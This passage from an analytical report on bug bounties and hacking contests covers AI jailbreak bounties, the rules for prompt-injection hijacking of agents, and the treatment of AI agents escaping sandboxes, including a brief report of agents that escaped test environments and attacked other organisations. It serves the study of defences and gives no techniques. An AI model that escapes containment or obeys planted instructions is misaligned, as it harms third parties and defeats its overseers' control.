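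Anthropic at first gave testers credit to spend on its models, but later gave them access to a dedicated version instead, partly to prevent misuse. It left out of its counts anyone whose requests the filters rarely blocked, since they might have joined for the free access. Testers worked better once they had sample questions and could see how Anthropic would mark them. Anthropic also moved money from partial successes to universal ones, which focused effort on the greatest danger but gave testers less reason to report smaller flaws.

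During the demonstration, Willison had expressed disappointment that Anthropic set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, because a method that answered only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps.

His objection became more pressing in June 2026, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. According to HEAL Security, the company said beforehand that an external bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. A researcher known as Pliny the Liberator soon claimed to have bypassed the filters. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that Anthropic said his examples did not prove a real jailbreak of its core safety systems. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, writes that Anthropic disabled the model after the episode drew regulators' attention. Hall's company, 0DIN,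 had found that 11 jailbreaks it already knew about worked on the first day.

0DIN has a commercial interest in jailbreak testing, but its own figures show progress, with working jailbreaks falling from 130 on Claude Opus 4.7 to 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. Its result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, because a jailbreak can work on some requests without being universal. But customers who heard only that 1,000 hours of testing had found no universal jailbreak could easily have assumed that old methods no longer worked. Anthropic has since restored Fable 5 and published a draft scale for rating how severe a jailbreak is. The scale could help outsiders judge partial successes if Anthropic also publishes how many jailbreaks it finds at each level.

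### OpenAI's public and private programmes

OpenAI at first excluded its models' behaviour from its bounty. It explained, in a statement quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*, that such problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". That is a fair description of most jailbreaks, but not of sandbox flaws, which engineers can usually repair like any other software flaw.

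OpenAI raised its top bounty for ordinary security flaws from $20,000 to $100,000 in 2025, according to its *Security on the path to AGI*. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT or Codex earns up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000. Bonuses for a well-documented report and for the finder's record with the programme can bring the total to $172,000. OpenAI also plans short campaigns with their own bonus pools for testing new features, which would be a natural place to try out a contest on a new sandbox.

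The $172,000 is separate from the security sprint that OpenAI announced in the same week of November 2026. In the sprint, researchers from the security company Cathedral will work with OpenAI's staff to attack OpenAI's systems, using OpenAI's models. OpenAI calls the sprint "internal", although it includes outsiders. It is private red teaming, so the public cannot enter by submitting an attack.

Researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into OpenAI without such an arrangement, as CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reported in September.

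OpenAI has run private bounties for biological hazards since 2025. In July 2026 it made them a permanent programme and raised the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000. Accepted applicants must sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the company decides case by case whether to pay for a partial success (OpenAI, 2026). Its announcement gave no results from the earlier rounds, so the public cannot tell whether anyone had won or whether that influenced the decision to raise the reward.

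The safety bounty, which opened in March 2026, is public. It pays for planted text that hijacks a user's agent, but only if OpenAI can reproduce the attack at least half the time (OpenAI, 2026). This threshold makes reports easier to check, but it is far too high as a measure of danger, because an attacker can keep trying, as entrants did in Gray Swan's contests. The maximum reward is $7,500 (Quinn, *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*), less than a sixth of what OpenAI offers for a universal biology jailbreak.

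### Which programmes pay for an escape

No bounty at the three largest American developers is devoted to escapes, and whether one earns money depends on how the finder got out.

Someone who broke out of ChatGPT's code sandbox into OpenAI's servers would have a strong claim to the company's security bounty. The original 2023 rules treated running code inside the sandbox as a normal feature and asked anyone who claimed to have escaped it for proof. It is harder to say whether a Codex escape would qualify, because Codex runs on customers' machines and they can change its settings. OpenAI now lists Codex as a core product, but in April 2026 it rejected the ZDI's report of a Codex sandbox bypass as out of scope. The safety bounty covers harmful actions by an agent if the finder can show plausible and material harm. That could include an agent that breaks out by itself, but only in a publicly available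 product.

Anthropic moved its handling of reported flaws into a single bounty on HackerOne in May 2026. The rules cover Claude Code but exclude one plausible way for it to escape containment. In an optional mode, Claude Code edits files in its working folder without asking, and other software on the machine may then run those files. Anthropic doesn't count this as a vulnerability because it holds the user who chose the mode responsible. That is defensible as a rule for payment, since the user accepted the risk, but a company assessing containment would still want to know how often this happens. Anthropic also warns that it will probably close some reports as duplicates because it is already working on a broader repair.

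Google handles reports about Google DeepMind's models through its company-wide bounties. In October 2025 it opened one for AI products, offering up to $20,000 for the most serious attacks on its main products, or $30,000 with bonuses. The highest-paid category was "rogue actions", in which an attacker makes an AI product do something harmful in a victim's account, such as unlocking a door through a smart-home system. Jailbreaks were excluded. An escape from a Gemini sandbox onto Google's servers would presumably fall under the company's general security bounty. Google's kvmCTF pays up to $250,000 for an escape from a virtual machine that Google sets aside for the purpose.

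These bounties mostly protect products. However high the reward, outsiders could not have examined the private test environments from which models escaped in 2026.

### What testers have to accept

Testers who join a private bounty give up some freedom in return for access and possibly money. Anthropic asked applicants for its first jailbreak bounty about their experience, and its later terms cover how it stores and uses testers' submissions. OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement for the biology bounty is more restrictive, because it bars testers who find a serious weakness from warning anyone else without permission.

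Public bounties are less restrictive but still limit publication. In its 2023 disclosure policy, OpenAI asked finders to keep details confidential until its security team authorised their release, which it aimed to do within 90 days. This target is weaker than Project Zero's deadline because finders must keep waiting if OpenAI misses it. In November 2025 OpenAI (2025) committed to publishing entries in the public catalogue of software flaws for security problems that outsiders report, crediting the finders. These entries give researchers a public record of their work and let other companies learn that a flaw existed.

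Testers also need protection from the company whose model they test. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) argues that AI companies' terms of service discourage honest safety research. The terms forbid users from making a model produce harmful material, which testers often have to do. The company can then close a tester's account or threaten legal action, so some researchers avoid the work or keep quiet about what they find.

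Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow disclosure rules, and also protect them from losing their accounts. They did not regard invited access as a substitute, because the company decides who gets it and can favour people it expects to be friendly. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), also by Longpre and colleagues, adds that a flaw in one AI system often affects others. It calls for standard report forms, disclosure programmes that cover more than security flaws, and a way to pass a report to every developer concerned.

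A developer might reply that a broad promise would protect criminals who call themselves researchers when caught. That risk is real, but a company can manage it by making the promise depend on conduct it can check, such as reporting promptly and leaving other people's data alone. Such a promise is harder to write for escapes. A successful entrant reaches a machine that the sandbox was meant to keep out of reach, so the rules have to specify what the entrant may do there and when to stop. The host also cannot give permission on behalf of other companies. OpenAI's safety bounty, for example, requires people who test connections between agents and outside tools to follow the tool operators' terms.

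Practice since 2024 has improved unevenly. The disclosure programme that Anthropic (2026) closed in May carried HackerOne's "gold standard" safe harbour, a standard promise covering good-faith security research. HackerOne has a separate label for protecting AI research, but it was blank in the programme's record. Nobody may have filled it in, but a tester would have had reason to ask whether the existing promise covered attempts to manipulate a model.

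A promise not to sue is also of limited use if nobody reads the report. On 5 December 2026, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) relayed a complaint from a researcher who, with colleagues from CERT, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, had described several ways around Claude's protections in July. The researcher said that Anthropic had not answered and that a jailbreak still worked. This is only the researcher's account, but a public contest with fixed dates and a named team of judges would at least make it harder to leave reports unanswered.

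### What the European code requires

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a set of voluntary commitments that developers can use to show they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. The code's safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models and covers bounties, outside testers and attempts by models to escape containment.

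The chapter gives bug bounties as one example of how a developer can monitor a model after release. It also lists competitive bounties among its security measures, to encourage the public to test "public-facing endpoints", meaning services reachable over the internet. A developer could satisfy that wording without letting outsiders test the research network where the Hugging Face breach began.

The chapter is more demanding about outside testers. Developers must normally have qualified independent evaluators test a model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find anyone suitable. After release, developers must give enough independent evaluators free access to the model, including versions with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to take legal action against these evaluators over their tests or findings, provided the evaluators follow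 conditions much like those of an ordinary safe harbour. A developer's disclosure policy may normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

This is close to what Longpre and colleagues had asked for, but it protects evaluators the developer has given access, so a stranger who finds a flaw using an ordinary account has a weaker claim. The deadline is still a considerable improvement on an open-ended confidentiality agreement, and a developer could adopt it for a public contest.

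The chapter treats a model that tries to escape as an insider threat, alongside dishonest employees. It lists sandboxes as one protection, mainly to stop a model from copying its own parameters (the numbers that make up a trained model) to another computer. The agents that escaped in July attacked other organisations instead. A developer that tests its sandbox only against parameter theft, which means moving a large file, could miss the small amounts of traffic such an attack needs. The code calls for regular outside security reviews and red teaming, but it does not require a public attempt to break the sandbox.

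### Why developers prefer to invite

The best reason to invite testers rather than hold an open call is that some tests produce dangerous material. A successful biology jailbreak yields instructions that could help kill people, and a grader that confirms the answer makes those instructions more useful. Anthropic took a risk by giving the public an automatic grader for questions about chemical weapons, even for a week. A developer that screens applicants can reduce the chance that somebody takes part to learn the answers. Confidentiality also gives the developer time to fix a weakness shared by every copy of the model, and lets it test safeguards before launch, when they are easiest to change.

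These reasons apply much less to containment. An entrant who retrieves a planted secret learns nothing harmful from it, and the escape method can stay private until there is a fix, as in kernelCTF. Biological hazards are therefore a weak reason for a developer to keep its sandbox tests private.

A company that decides who tests, what counts as success and whether the results appear can also use that control to publish only the tests it passes. Anthropic deserves credit for announcing that the public had beaten its filters and for disclosing the failures of later versions, but it did so voluntarily, and OpenAI has disclosed much less about its biology bounties. Developers could keep the hazardous details secret and still commit in advance to publishing the number of testers, the hours they worked, the definition of success and the number of partial and complete breaks.

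## The SDMI challenge and the Tianfu Cup: who controls what a contest finds

In 2000 the music industry invited the public to break its copy-protection technology, paid only winners who agreed to keep quiet, and then threatened a research team that had turned the money down. In 2018 an entrant at a Chinese contest took over an iPhone, and attackers used the same flaw against Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China, before Apple fixed it. Both hosts got the working attacks they wanted from skilled people, but problems arose from who was allowed to know about those attacks and when.

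### The SDMI challenge

The Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI) was a consortium of companies that wanted to stop music players from playing unauthorised copies. It planned to rely on watermarks, inaudible signals in a recording that indicate what a device may do with the music. In September 2000, SDMI asked the public to attack the technologies it was considering.

Craver, McGregor and colleagues entered the challenge on a team led by Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, and describe it in *Reading Between the Lines*. The challenge ran from 15 September to 8 October and had six parts, four of them about watermarks. For each watermark, entrants received one song with and without the mark, and a second song only with it. They had to make the mark in the second song undetectable without changing how the song sounded, then submit the result to an automatic checker.

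SDMI did not explain how the marks worked or supply software for detecting them. When the checker rejected a file, entrants could not tell whether the mark had survived or the sound had become too poor. One of the two other parts came with no music, so the team never started on it. In October the team published a list of questions and answers, which Horns (2000) reposted with the team's *Statement Regarding the SDMI Challenge*. In the list, the team pointed out that anyone who bought a player with this technology could test files faster than with SDMI's checker and learn more from the results.

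The team removed all four watermarks anyway, and SDMI's server confirmed it. SDMI replied that the attacks had degraded the sound. It later acknowledged two successful attacks without naming the people behind them, according to Computerworld's *SDMI attempts to quash researcher's findings*. According to eWeek's *Sound Hack?*, the official result was that entrants broke one of six technologies. Both reports can be right if the two attacks were on the same technology. Craver and colleagues say their two attacks on one watermark passed SDMI's listening test after the contest, so poor sound cannot explain all of their results.

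The prize for each technology was $10,000, split among the successful entrants. To collect it, they had to sign away all rights to discuss their findings. Felten's team gave up the money so that it could publish. This was an easy choice for academics, whose careers depend on publishing, so SDMI's terms silenced only entrants who would have said little in public anyway.

### The threat to Felten's paper

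A workshop on information hiding accepted the team's paper in February 2001. According to the timeline in EFF's *Frequently Asked Questions about Felten & USENIX v. RIAA Legal Case*, Felten sent the paper on 31 March to Verance, the company behind one of the watermarks, and received a threatening letter from it on 6 April. Three days later he received a second letter, from Matthew Oppenheim, secretary of the SDMI Foundation and a senior lawyer at the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA). In *RIAA/SDMI Legal Threat Letter (April 9, 2001)*, Oppenheim (2001) asked Felten to withdraw the paper and make sure the workshop destroyed its copies. He copied the letter to Princeton's general counsel and the commander of the naval laboratory where the workshop's programme chair worked.

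Entrants had clicked to accept an agreement before they downloaded the music. Oppenheim read it as permitting them only to attack the samples during the contest. He argued that publishing the methods fell outside that permission and exposed the team to legal action under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 American law against getting around copy protection and supplying the means to do so. The agreement also preserved the legal rights of the companies whose technologies were under attack. Publication could hurt Verance, whose watermark was already in commercial use.

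Felten's team read the same terms differently. According to *The ACM Declaration in Felten v. RIAA*, a commentary from the main American society of computer scientists, the researchers held that SDMI had explicitly allowed them to study the technologies. In their reading, only people who accepted the prize had to keep quiet, and they had not accepted it. EFF had called for a boycott before the contest, partly because it thought entrants could be sued.

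Felten withdrew the paper on 26 April, the day he was due to present it. In a statement to the workshop, circulated by Farber (2001), he promised to keep fighting for the right to publish. On 6 June the team and USENIX, a computing association that had accepted the paper for its August symposium, sued for a court declaration that publication was lawful. The RIAA promised not to sue over the symposium, and the team presented its work there, less than four months after the original date.

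According to EFF (2001), a federal judge dismissed the case on 28 November after less than 25 minutes of argument, without considering free speech. The researchers did not appeal. EFF's *Security Researchers Drop Scientific Censorship Case* (2002) explains that they relied on assurances from the government and the RIAA. The government had told the court that the law did not cover scientists studying such technologies, and the RIAA now said that Felten should publish. Felten would have preferred an enforceable ruling. The case ended without a court deciding how far a contest's terms can restrict an entrant who declines the prize.

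SDMI could have defended a delay more easily if it had needed time for a repair. Felten's team doubted that a repair was possible, because every player would have to contain the watermark detector, and anyone who owned a player could take it apart. If nobody can fix a flaw, keeping it secret mainly helps the seller find buyers. Entrants who signed SDMI's confidentiality agreement also gave up their right to speak altogether, whereas under a coordinated disclosure policy they would only have had to wait.

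A sandbox contest could easily repeat this dispute, because its host cannot make promises for other companies whose software an escape may pass through. The terms should let every entrant, paid or not, publish once the flaw is fixed or a set date passes, and the host's promise not to sue should continue after the contest closes. The host should also ask its main suppliers to promise not to sue before it invites entrants.

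### The Tianfu Cup and an iPhone attack

Chinese teams won many of the prizes at Pwn2Own until 2017. That year Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, argued that Chinese researchers and their discoveries should stay in China because of their strategic value. Beijing then banned its citizens from foreign hacking contests, according to The Conversation's *A Chinese hacking competition may have given Beijing new ways to spy*, and the Tianfu Cup began in 2018 as a domestic replacement.

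The first Tianfu Cup, in November 2018, offered more than $1 million in prizes. Qixun Zhao of Qihoo 360 won the top prize of $200,000 for an attack he called Chaos, which combined several flaws to get from the Safari browser to the kernel of the iPhone's operating system. According to a description quoted in OODA Loop's *The Tianfu Cup iOS PoC Exploits and the Future*, an attacker could use it to take over any iPhone whose owner visited a malicious page.

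In early 2019 Google found a small group of hacked websites that attacked their visitors' iPhones. Schneier, in *Massive iPhone Hack Targets Uyghurs*, reports Google's finding that the sites did not select among their visitors and that opening one was enough for an attack. The attackers instead selected their victims by choosing which websites to use.

Several parties supplied different parts of what is now known about the link to the contest:

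- Google's researchers noted that an unnamed attacker had also found the flaw behind Zhao's winning entry.
- Journalists reported that the targets were Uyghurs and that the hackers had links to the Chinese government.
- Apple confirmed the attack and said that it had lasted about two months. Techdirt's *Chinese Government's Hacker Competition Is Being Used To Find Exploits* (2021) quotes MIT Technology Review's observation that these were the months between Zhao's win and Apple's fix.
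- American officials told MIT Technology Review that the attack had come out of the contest, as the extract in Slashdot's *How China Turned a Prize-Winning iPhone Hack Against the Uyghurs* reports.

There is therefore good evidence that attackers used the flaw against Uyghurs before the fix, but the handover is an inference. No public document shows who passed the attack on or whether Zhao knew, and the American officials did not publish their evidence. Coincidence is possible, since people often find the same flaw independently, but it is less likely because the other finder would also have had to start using the flaw just after Zhao demonstrated it.

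Apple fixed the flaw in about two months, faster than the 90 days that Project Zero then gave software makers. That was a good result by the usual measure of disclosure, the time from report to repair, but it did not protect the victims because somebody hostile had the attack from the start. Reporting promptly to the maker is not enough if the host can't also account for everyone else who has seen the exploit. Google's kernelCTF reduces this risk by accepting only a hash of the exploit until a patch exists.

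### China's reporting rule and the contest's return

China has legally required part of this flow of information since 1 September 2021, when the Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products took effect. Companies that supply such products in China must report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of it. The regulations also forbid anyone to disclose an unpublished flaw to a foreign organisation other than the product's maker.

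This rule came nearly three years after the first Tianfu Cup, so it cannot explain how anyone else got Zhao's attack. Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security company SentinelOne, says that before the rule, entrants' findings went to the state for use in its operations.

The two-day rule also matters to hosts outside China. If entrants find a flaw in Linux, any distributor or cloud company that hears of it early and supplies products in China might have to tell the ministry while most users are still exposed. A researcher in China who finds the flaw faces a different problem because the foreign company running the contest may not count as the maker of Linux. A host's contest rules cannot remove either problem, but the host can keep the list of early recipients short.

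The contest grew quickly. According to *The Tianfu Cup*, a message to an Australian mailing list, eleven entrants in Chengdu broke 13 of 16 targets in October 2021, including virtualisation software. They won $1.9 million in total, of which $654,500 went to one team.

The Tianfu Cup then became much harder to follow. It was not held in 2024 or 2025. Briefly's *China Revives Tianfu Cup Hacking Contest Under Increased Secrecy* reports that it returned on 29 and 30 January 2026, now apparently organised by the Ministry of Public Security, which runs China's police. VPNCentral's *China Relaunches Tianfu Cup Hacking Contest with Government Control and Secrecy* puts the total prize pool at about $140,000, less than Zhao won by himself in 2018. The targets included the iPhone 17, Windows 11, Ubuntu and VMware ESXi. The organisers blocked access to the website from abroad and published no results.

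So nobody outside the contest knows whether entrants broke ESXi in January or, if they did, whether its maker has heard. AI developers that run agents on such software can't treat the lack of news as evidence that it is secure.

The Tianfu Cup is also one of many hacking competitions in China. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, counted 129 different ones since 2004, with 45 to 56 held in each of the last three years it studied. Their backers include the armed forces and the ministries responsible for police and intelligence. Many are capture-the-flag exercises, which train people on flaws the organisers have planted, so these contests need not reveal anything about real products.

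Governments elsewhere also want access to attacks. VUPEN kept its Chrome escape for government customers in 2012, and Gray Swan gave British and American institutes every attack from its late 2025 contest. Gray Swan's arrangement is easier to accept because it was public and the institutes' role was to study defences. An AI developer that hosts a contest should be equally open about any government that will receive the entries, so people can decide whether to take part.

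### What an unclaimed prize proves

The entrants discussed so far had findings to hand over. A contest may also end with no one claiming the prize, and the host will be tempted to present that as proof of security.

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier made the classic argument against cracking contests in his newsletter, *Crypto-Gram* (Schneier, 1998). He argued that most are unfair because entrants get less information than a real attacker would and must win in a way the host has defined. He gave the example of FEAL, an encryption method from the 1980s. Nobody won the prize its designers offered for decoding a message, but cryptographers later broke FEAL repeatedly.

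He also complained that a contest does not control who does the work. Ten people might spend 100 hours each on it, but if they all try the same things, that is not 1,000 hours of analysis. The prize is also usually too small. At $125 an hour, which he considered a conservative rate for an expert, $10,000 pays for two weeks of work. He thought $100,000 might be worth a look but would not cover a thorough job, and that $1 million "starts to become interesting". The expert might still find nothing, lose to somebody faster or never get paid.

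A reply on the cypherpunks mailing list that month added that a successful entrant might not tell anyone, because using the attack after the product goes on sale can pay better.

People who favour large prizes can accept most of this, because Schneier made exceptions. He approved of the security company RSA's contests to factor large numbers, which worked because researchers already cared about the problem. His own company was offering $10,000 for the best analysis of its new cipher, Twofish. He considered that contest fair because the design was public and any kind of result could win. Vercel's challenge came fairly close to this standard, since entrants could win in many ways and much of the code between the sandbox and the host was open source.

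Its top award of $50,000 would have bought only 400 hours at Schneier's 1998 rate. Yet pwn.ai had a lead within three days, with a language model doing much of the reasoning. If AI reduces the hours that an attack takes, a given prize pays for a more thorough search than it did in 1998. This weakens his point about money but not his other points.

An unclaimed prize is more reassuring the more likely entrants were to find and report a flaw if one existed. Suppose 100 sandboxes each get a contest, and half of them have a flaw that a skilled outsider could find. If entrants report such a flaw 30% of the time, they report 15 of the 50 flaws, which leaves 85 contests without a winner. In 35 of those 85, the sandbox is still flawed, so an unclaimed prize lowers the chance of a flaw only from 50% to about 41%.

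If entrants would report the flaw 90% of the time, only five flaws go unreported. The prize then goes unclaimed in 55 contests, and the sandbox is flawed in five of them, or about 9%. In general, if *p* is the chance of a flaw before the contest and *d* is the chance that entrants would report it, the chance of a flaw after the prize goes unclaimed is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

| Chance of a findable flaw before the contest | After no winner, if entrants would report it 30% of the time | After no winner, if entrants would report it 90% of the time |
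|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 9% |
| 90% | 86% | 47% |

The lower row is probably more accurate for a sandbox that depends on the Linux kernel, where researchers in 2026 found flaws that were 16 and 18 years old. Even after an excellent contest, there would be close to a 50% chance that a flaw remains.

The reply on the cypherpunks list can be included in this calculation. If entrants would find the flaw 90% of the time but half of them would keep it for themselves, the chance of a report is only 45%. A host that put the chance of a flaw at 50% before the contest would still put it at about 35% if nobody reported one. It would take seven unclaimed prizes, each with a 30% chance of drawing a report if the flaw exists, to match one with a 90% chance, assuming each contest brings in people with new ideas.

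No host knows *d* exactly, but a host could roughly estimate it by secretly planting a flaw of realistic difficulty in a replica of its sandbox and seeing whether entrants report it. If no one reports the planted flaw, the host should not advertise that entrants found no real ones.

A successful attack shows that a system is weak without any of this arithmetic, even if the contest was poorly designed. SDMI's contest was unfair in nearly every way Schneier listed, but Felten's team still showed that the watermarks could be removed. Failed attacks are much evidence of a system's strength only if the contest was a good one.

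### The PHP2Shell challenge

In October 2026 news spread of PHP2Shell, an attack on PHP, the programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. Reports warned that it could let anyone run code on millions of servers, but some specialists doubted it worked well in practice. To test the attack, the security researcher James Pavur rented a server for $2.50 a month, installed a vulnerable version of PHP on it and hid the key to a Bitcoin wallet there (Pavur 2026, *Observations from Running stealmybitcoin.com*).

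The contest's page, *Steal my Bitcoin*, offered about $500 and showed the number of hours "without a successful hack". The web address of Tom's Hardware's *Bitcoin reward offered to anyone who could break into an unpatched server* still contains the wording of an early headline that described the server as unhacked. The article now reports that somebody won at 15:47 UTC on 25 October, after about 19 hours. By then, donations had raised the prize to $2,021.22.

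For part of that time the count meant nothing, because Pavur had published an ordinary static page and the attack needs a site that runs PHP. Users of the forum Hacker News noticed, and he changed the site on the Sunday, according to Jornal 24 Horas' *Desenvolvedor demonstra ataque com PHP2Shell e vence desafio* (2026). Until then entrants could not win with PHP2Shell, so *d* was zero for the flaw he wanted to test. The server also kept failing under the load, and the hosting company took it offline twice. The winner, a 26-year-old British security tester named Jaydip Modhwadia, said the attack itself took him about three hours.

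His win settled Pavur's first question, whether PHP2Shell worked outside a laboratory. A similar contest in 2014 had settled a dispute about Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software. *So... The Heartbleed Challenge has been completed* reports that Fedor Indutny apparently extracted a test server's secret key about three hours after the start. Website owners then knew they had to replace their own keys. Contests are well suited to questions like these that one success can answer.

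Pavur also asked whether relatively unskilled people could carry out the attack with AI and PHP's source code. He answered "not yet", because tens of thousands had tried, only two had managed to run the program that printed the key, and only Modhwadia had got the key out. That is weaker evidence, because Pavur's logs record about 20,000 internet addresses making serious contact with the challenge during the ten hours they cover, but not how long anyone worked or with what tools. His count also includes nine hours after Modhwadia's win, when the prize was gone. Someone with a reliable attack on PHP could also have found more valuable servers than this one.

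Pavur could have avoided the false start by running a working attack against his own server before he opened it. A host can test a sandbox the same way, by installing a known flaw on a closed copy and checking that its staff can use it to collect the planted secret. The host would then remove the flaw before the contest begins.

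## What bounty records show about crowds, prices and AI-written reports

How much an unclaimed prize proves depends on who tried to win it, and a single contest seldom records this well. Standing bounties have paid thousands of people over many years, so researchers can study whom they attract and what effect higher rewards have. Most of these studies date from when a convincing report took hours of skilled work to write. By 2026 a language model could write one in minutes, and several large programmes cut their rewards or stopped accepting reports.

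### What outsiders cost compared with staff

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined three years of rewards for flaws in the browsers Chrome and Firefox. Google paid about $580,000 in 501 bounties, and Mozilla paid about $570,000 in 190. Flaws reported for bounties made up 28% of the repaired flaws in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's.

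Rewards averaged $485 a day for Chrome and $658 for Firefox, according to Network Computing. Finifter and colleagues estimated that one developer on a browser security team cost about $500 a day. Each company therefore paid about the cost of one developer for reports of roughly a quarter of the flaws it fixed. The researchers judged bounties to be 2 to 100 times as cost-effective as hiring.

That comparison somewhat understates the cost of bounties, because the daily figures count only rewards. Staff still had to read the reports, reject the bad ones and repair the flaws. Both companies also needed their own security teams, since about three-quarters of the repaired flaws came from sources other than bounties.

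Google's rewards ran from $500 to $10,000, while Mozilla paid a flat $3,000, according to Infopackets' *Google, Mozilla Save Cash with Bug Bounty Programs*. Google got more than twice as many valid reports for the same money, perhaps because people liked the chance of a large reward. But the browsers had different designs, and Firefox had far more critical flaws, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the pay scale.

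Most participants were poorly paid. Most recipients in both programmes had earned only one reward. Black Duck quotes a Trail of Bits calculation that the seven most successful participants in a set of Facebook data averaged $34,255 a year. Trail of Bits sells security audits, which compete with bounties, but its figure is consistent with the browser study. Bounties are cheap partly because many people search for flaws without being paid.

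### Why new people find more

*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) analysed payments from 35 public programmes on HackerOne up to February 2016. Most discoveries came within weeks of a programme's launch, and the rate then fell roughly in proportion to 1/*t*^0.4, where *t* is the time since launch. By that formula, a programme receives about 40% as many valid reports in its tenth week as in its first, and about a fifth as many after a year. HackerOne (2019) reported a similar early rush, with 77% of new programmes receiving their first valid report within 24 hours.

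Individuals also ran out of discoveries. As a person found more flaws in one programme, the total reward grew, but the chance of getting that far fell faster. Maillart and colleagues multiplied the two to estimate the expected payoff, which fell in proportion to 1/*k*^0.45, where *k* is the number of flaws found. By the tenth flaw, it had fallen to about 35% of its starting value. For people who spread their work over several programmes, the expected payoff rose slowly.

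Their explanation is that each person's skills and habits help them find some flaws and miss others. Once those flaws are found, more hours from the same person add little, but someone new may find others. In the data, a programme with twice as many researchers had about 2.1 times as many discoveries. Maillart and colleagues therefore advise companies to recruit newcomers instead of focusing on keeping their best performers, and to publicise major changes in their software, which give everyone something new to examine.

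New programmes also took people away from old ones. In the simplest version of the analysis, each launch in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports at every existing programme. A contest may likewise draw some of its entrants away from existing bounty programmes.

The study can't show that doubling the number of entrants would double the number of flaws found. Software with many flaws attracts more people, and more of them earn bounties, which would produce the same pattern. The data came from payments, so they probably omit people who found nothing, and they don't include hours worked. The early rush is better established, and it favours short contests. It also suggests that a host would gain little by repeating a contest with the same entrants and an unchanged sandbox.

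### What a higher reward buys

Sridhar and Ng (2021) studied a large private set of HackerOne's data using instrumental variables, a statistical method for separating the effect of price from other reasons why one programme gets more reports than another. Agyemang summarises the main result as an elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2 at the median, which means that raising rewards by 10% brings only 1% to 2% more valid reports. If that held for large changes, doubling every reward would bring 7% to 15% more. Ng worked for HackerOne, but the company makes its money from bounties and had little to gain from this finding.

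Google's experience was more encouraging. In July 2024 it raised the top rewards in its main bounty by about 200%, after more than a decade with little change. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) analysed 957 flaws that 487 people reported to that programme in 2023 and 2024, using 367 flaws from Google programmes whose rewards had not changed as a comparison. Reports of high-value flaws increased significantly after the rise. Some came from veterans who had turned to more serious targets, and some from skilled people new to the programme.

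All of the study's authors worked at Google, and only six months of the main data came after the change, which is a short time because a flaw can take months to find. Google also launched a separate bounty for its cloud products in October 2024, which may have caused some of the increase. Google's was the only large programme that had raised its rewards in that period, so part of its gain may have been other companies' loss. If so, a developer would gain less from raising its prizes if its competitors did the same.

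The two results are compatible because Sridhar and Ng counted valid reports of every kind, whereas the improvement at Google was in the most valuable ones. A host with more money to spend should probably put it into the top prize. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi et al., 2023) likewise recommends steering outsiders towards the kinds of flaw attackers are likely to exploit.

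### One entrant's decision

Suppose a contest offers $50,000 for an escape from a sandbox with exactly one flaw that entrants could realistically find. Each entrant would need 200 hours and has a 20% chance of success, and the host pays only the first person to report the flaw. A client offers one entrant a private testing job at $100 an hour, or $20,000 for the same 200 hours, whatever the result.

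With no rivals, an entrant has a 20% chance of winning $50,000, which is worth $10,000 on average, half the fixed fee. Each rival reduces that average. If *n* equally skilled entrants work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8^*n*, and each is equally likely to be first.

| Number of entrants | Chance that the host gets a report | Chance that a successful entrant is too late | Average winnings per entrant | Average per hour |
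|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0% | $10,000 | $50 |
| 5 | 67% | 33% | $6,700 | $34 |
| 10 | 89% | 55% | $4,500 | $22 |
| 20 | 99% | 75% | $2,500 | $12 |

With ten entrants, two succeed on average, but the host pays at most one. More than half of the working escapes are duplicates, and the people who built them each get nothing for 200 hours of work. Ten more entrants would add 2,000 hours of work and raise the host's chance of receiving a report by only ten percentage points.

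The host still gets a bargain because entrants are paid only if they win. It pays about $44,600 on average for 2,000 hours of searching. At the fixed fee, the same money would hire two testers for 200 hours each, and together they would have only a 36% chance of finding the flaw. Some entrants will accept the risk of working unpaid because they enjoy the work, want the publicity or have a better than 20% chance of finding the flaw, but an experienced tester with steady clients has good reason not to enter.

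If an AI model cuts the work to 50 hours, the fixed fee for that time is only $5,000, and the contest pays better on average with up to seven rivals. But entrants who use the same model may look in the same places. In the extreme case, all ten succeed or fail together, so the host's chance of a report falls back to 20%, and when they succeed, nine of the ten have wasted their time.

Suppose each entrant also has a 30% chance of finding something smaller, such as a leak of some of the host machine's memory, without achieving an escape. If the contest pays only for escapes, the entrant has no financial reason to report the leak and may save it in the hope of completing the attack later. Adding a $10,000 prize for these smaller findings raises a lone entrant's average winnings from $10,000 to $13,000, and the chance that the organizer learns of a weakness from 20% to 50%. But if the smaller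 prize is too generous, people will collect small flaws and never attempt an escape.

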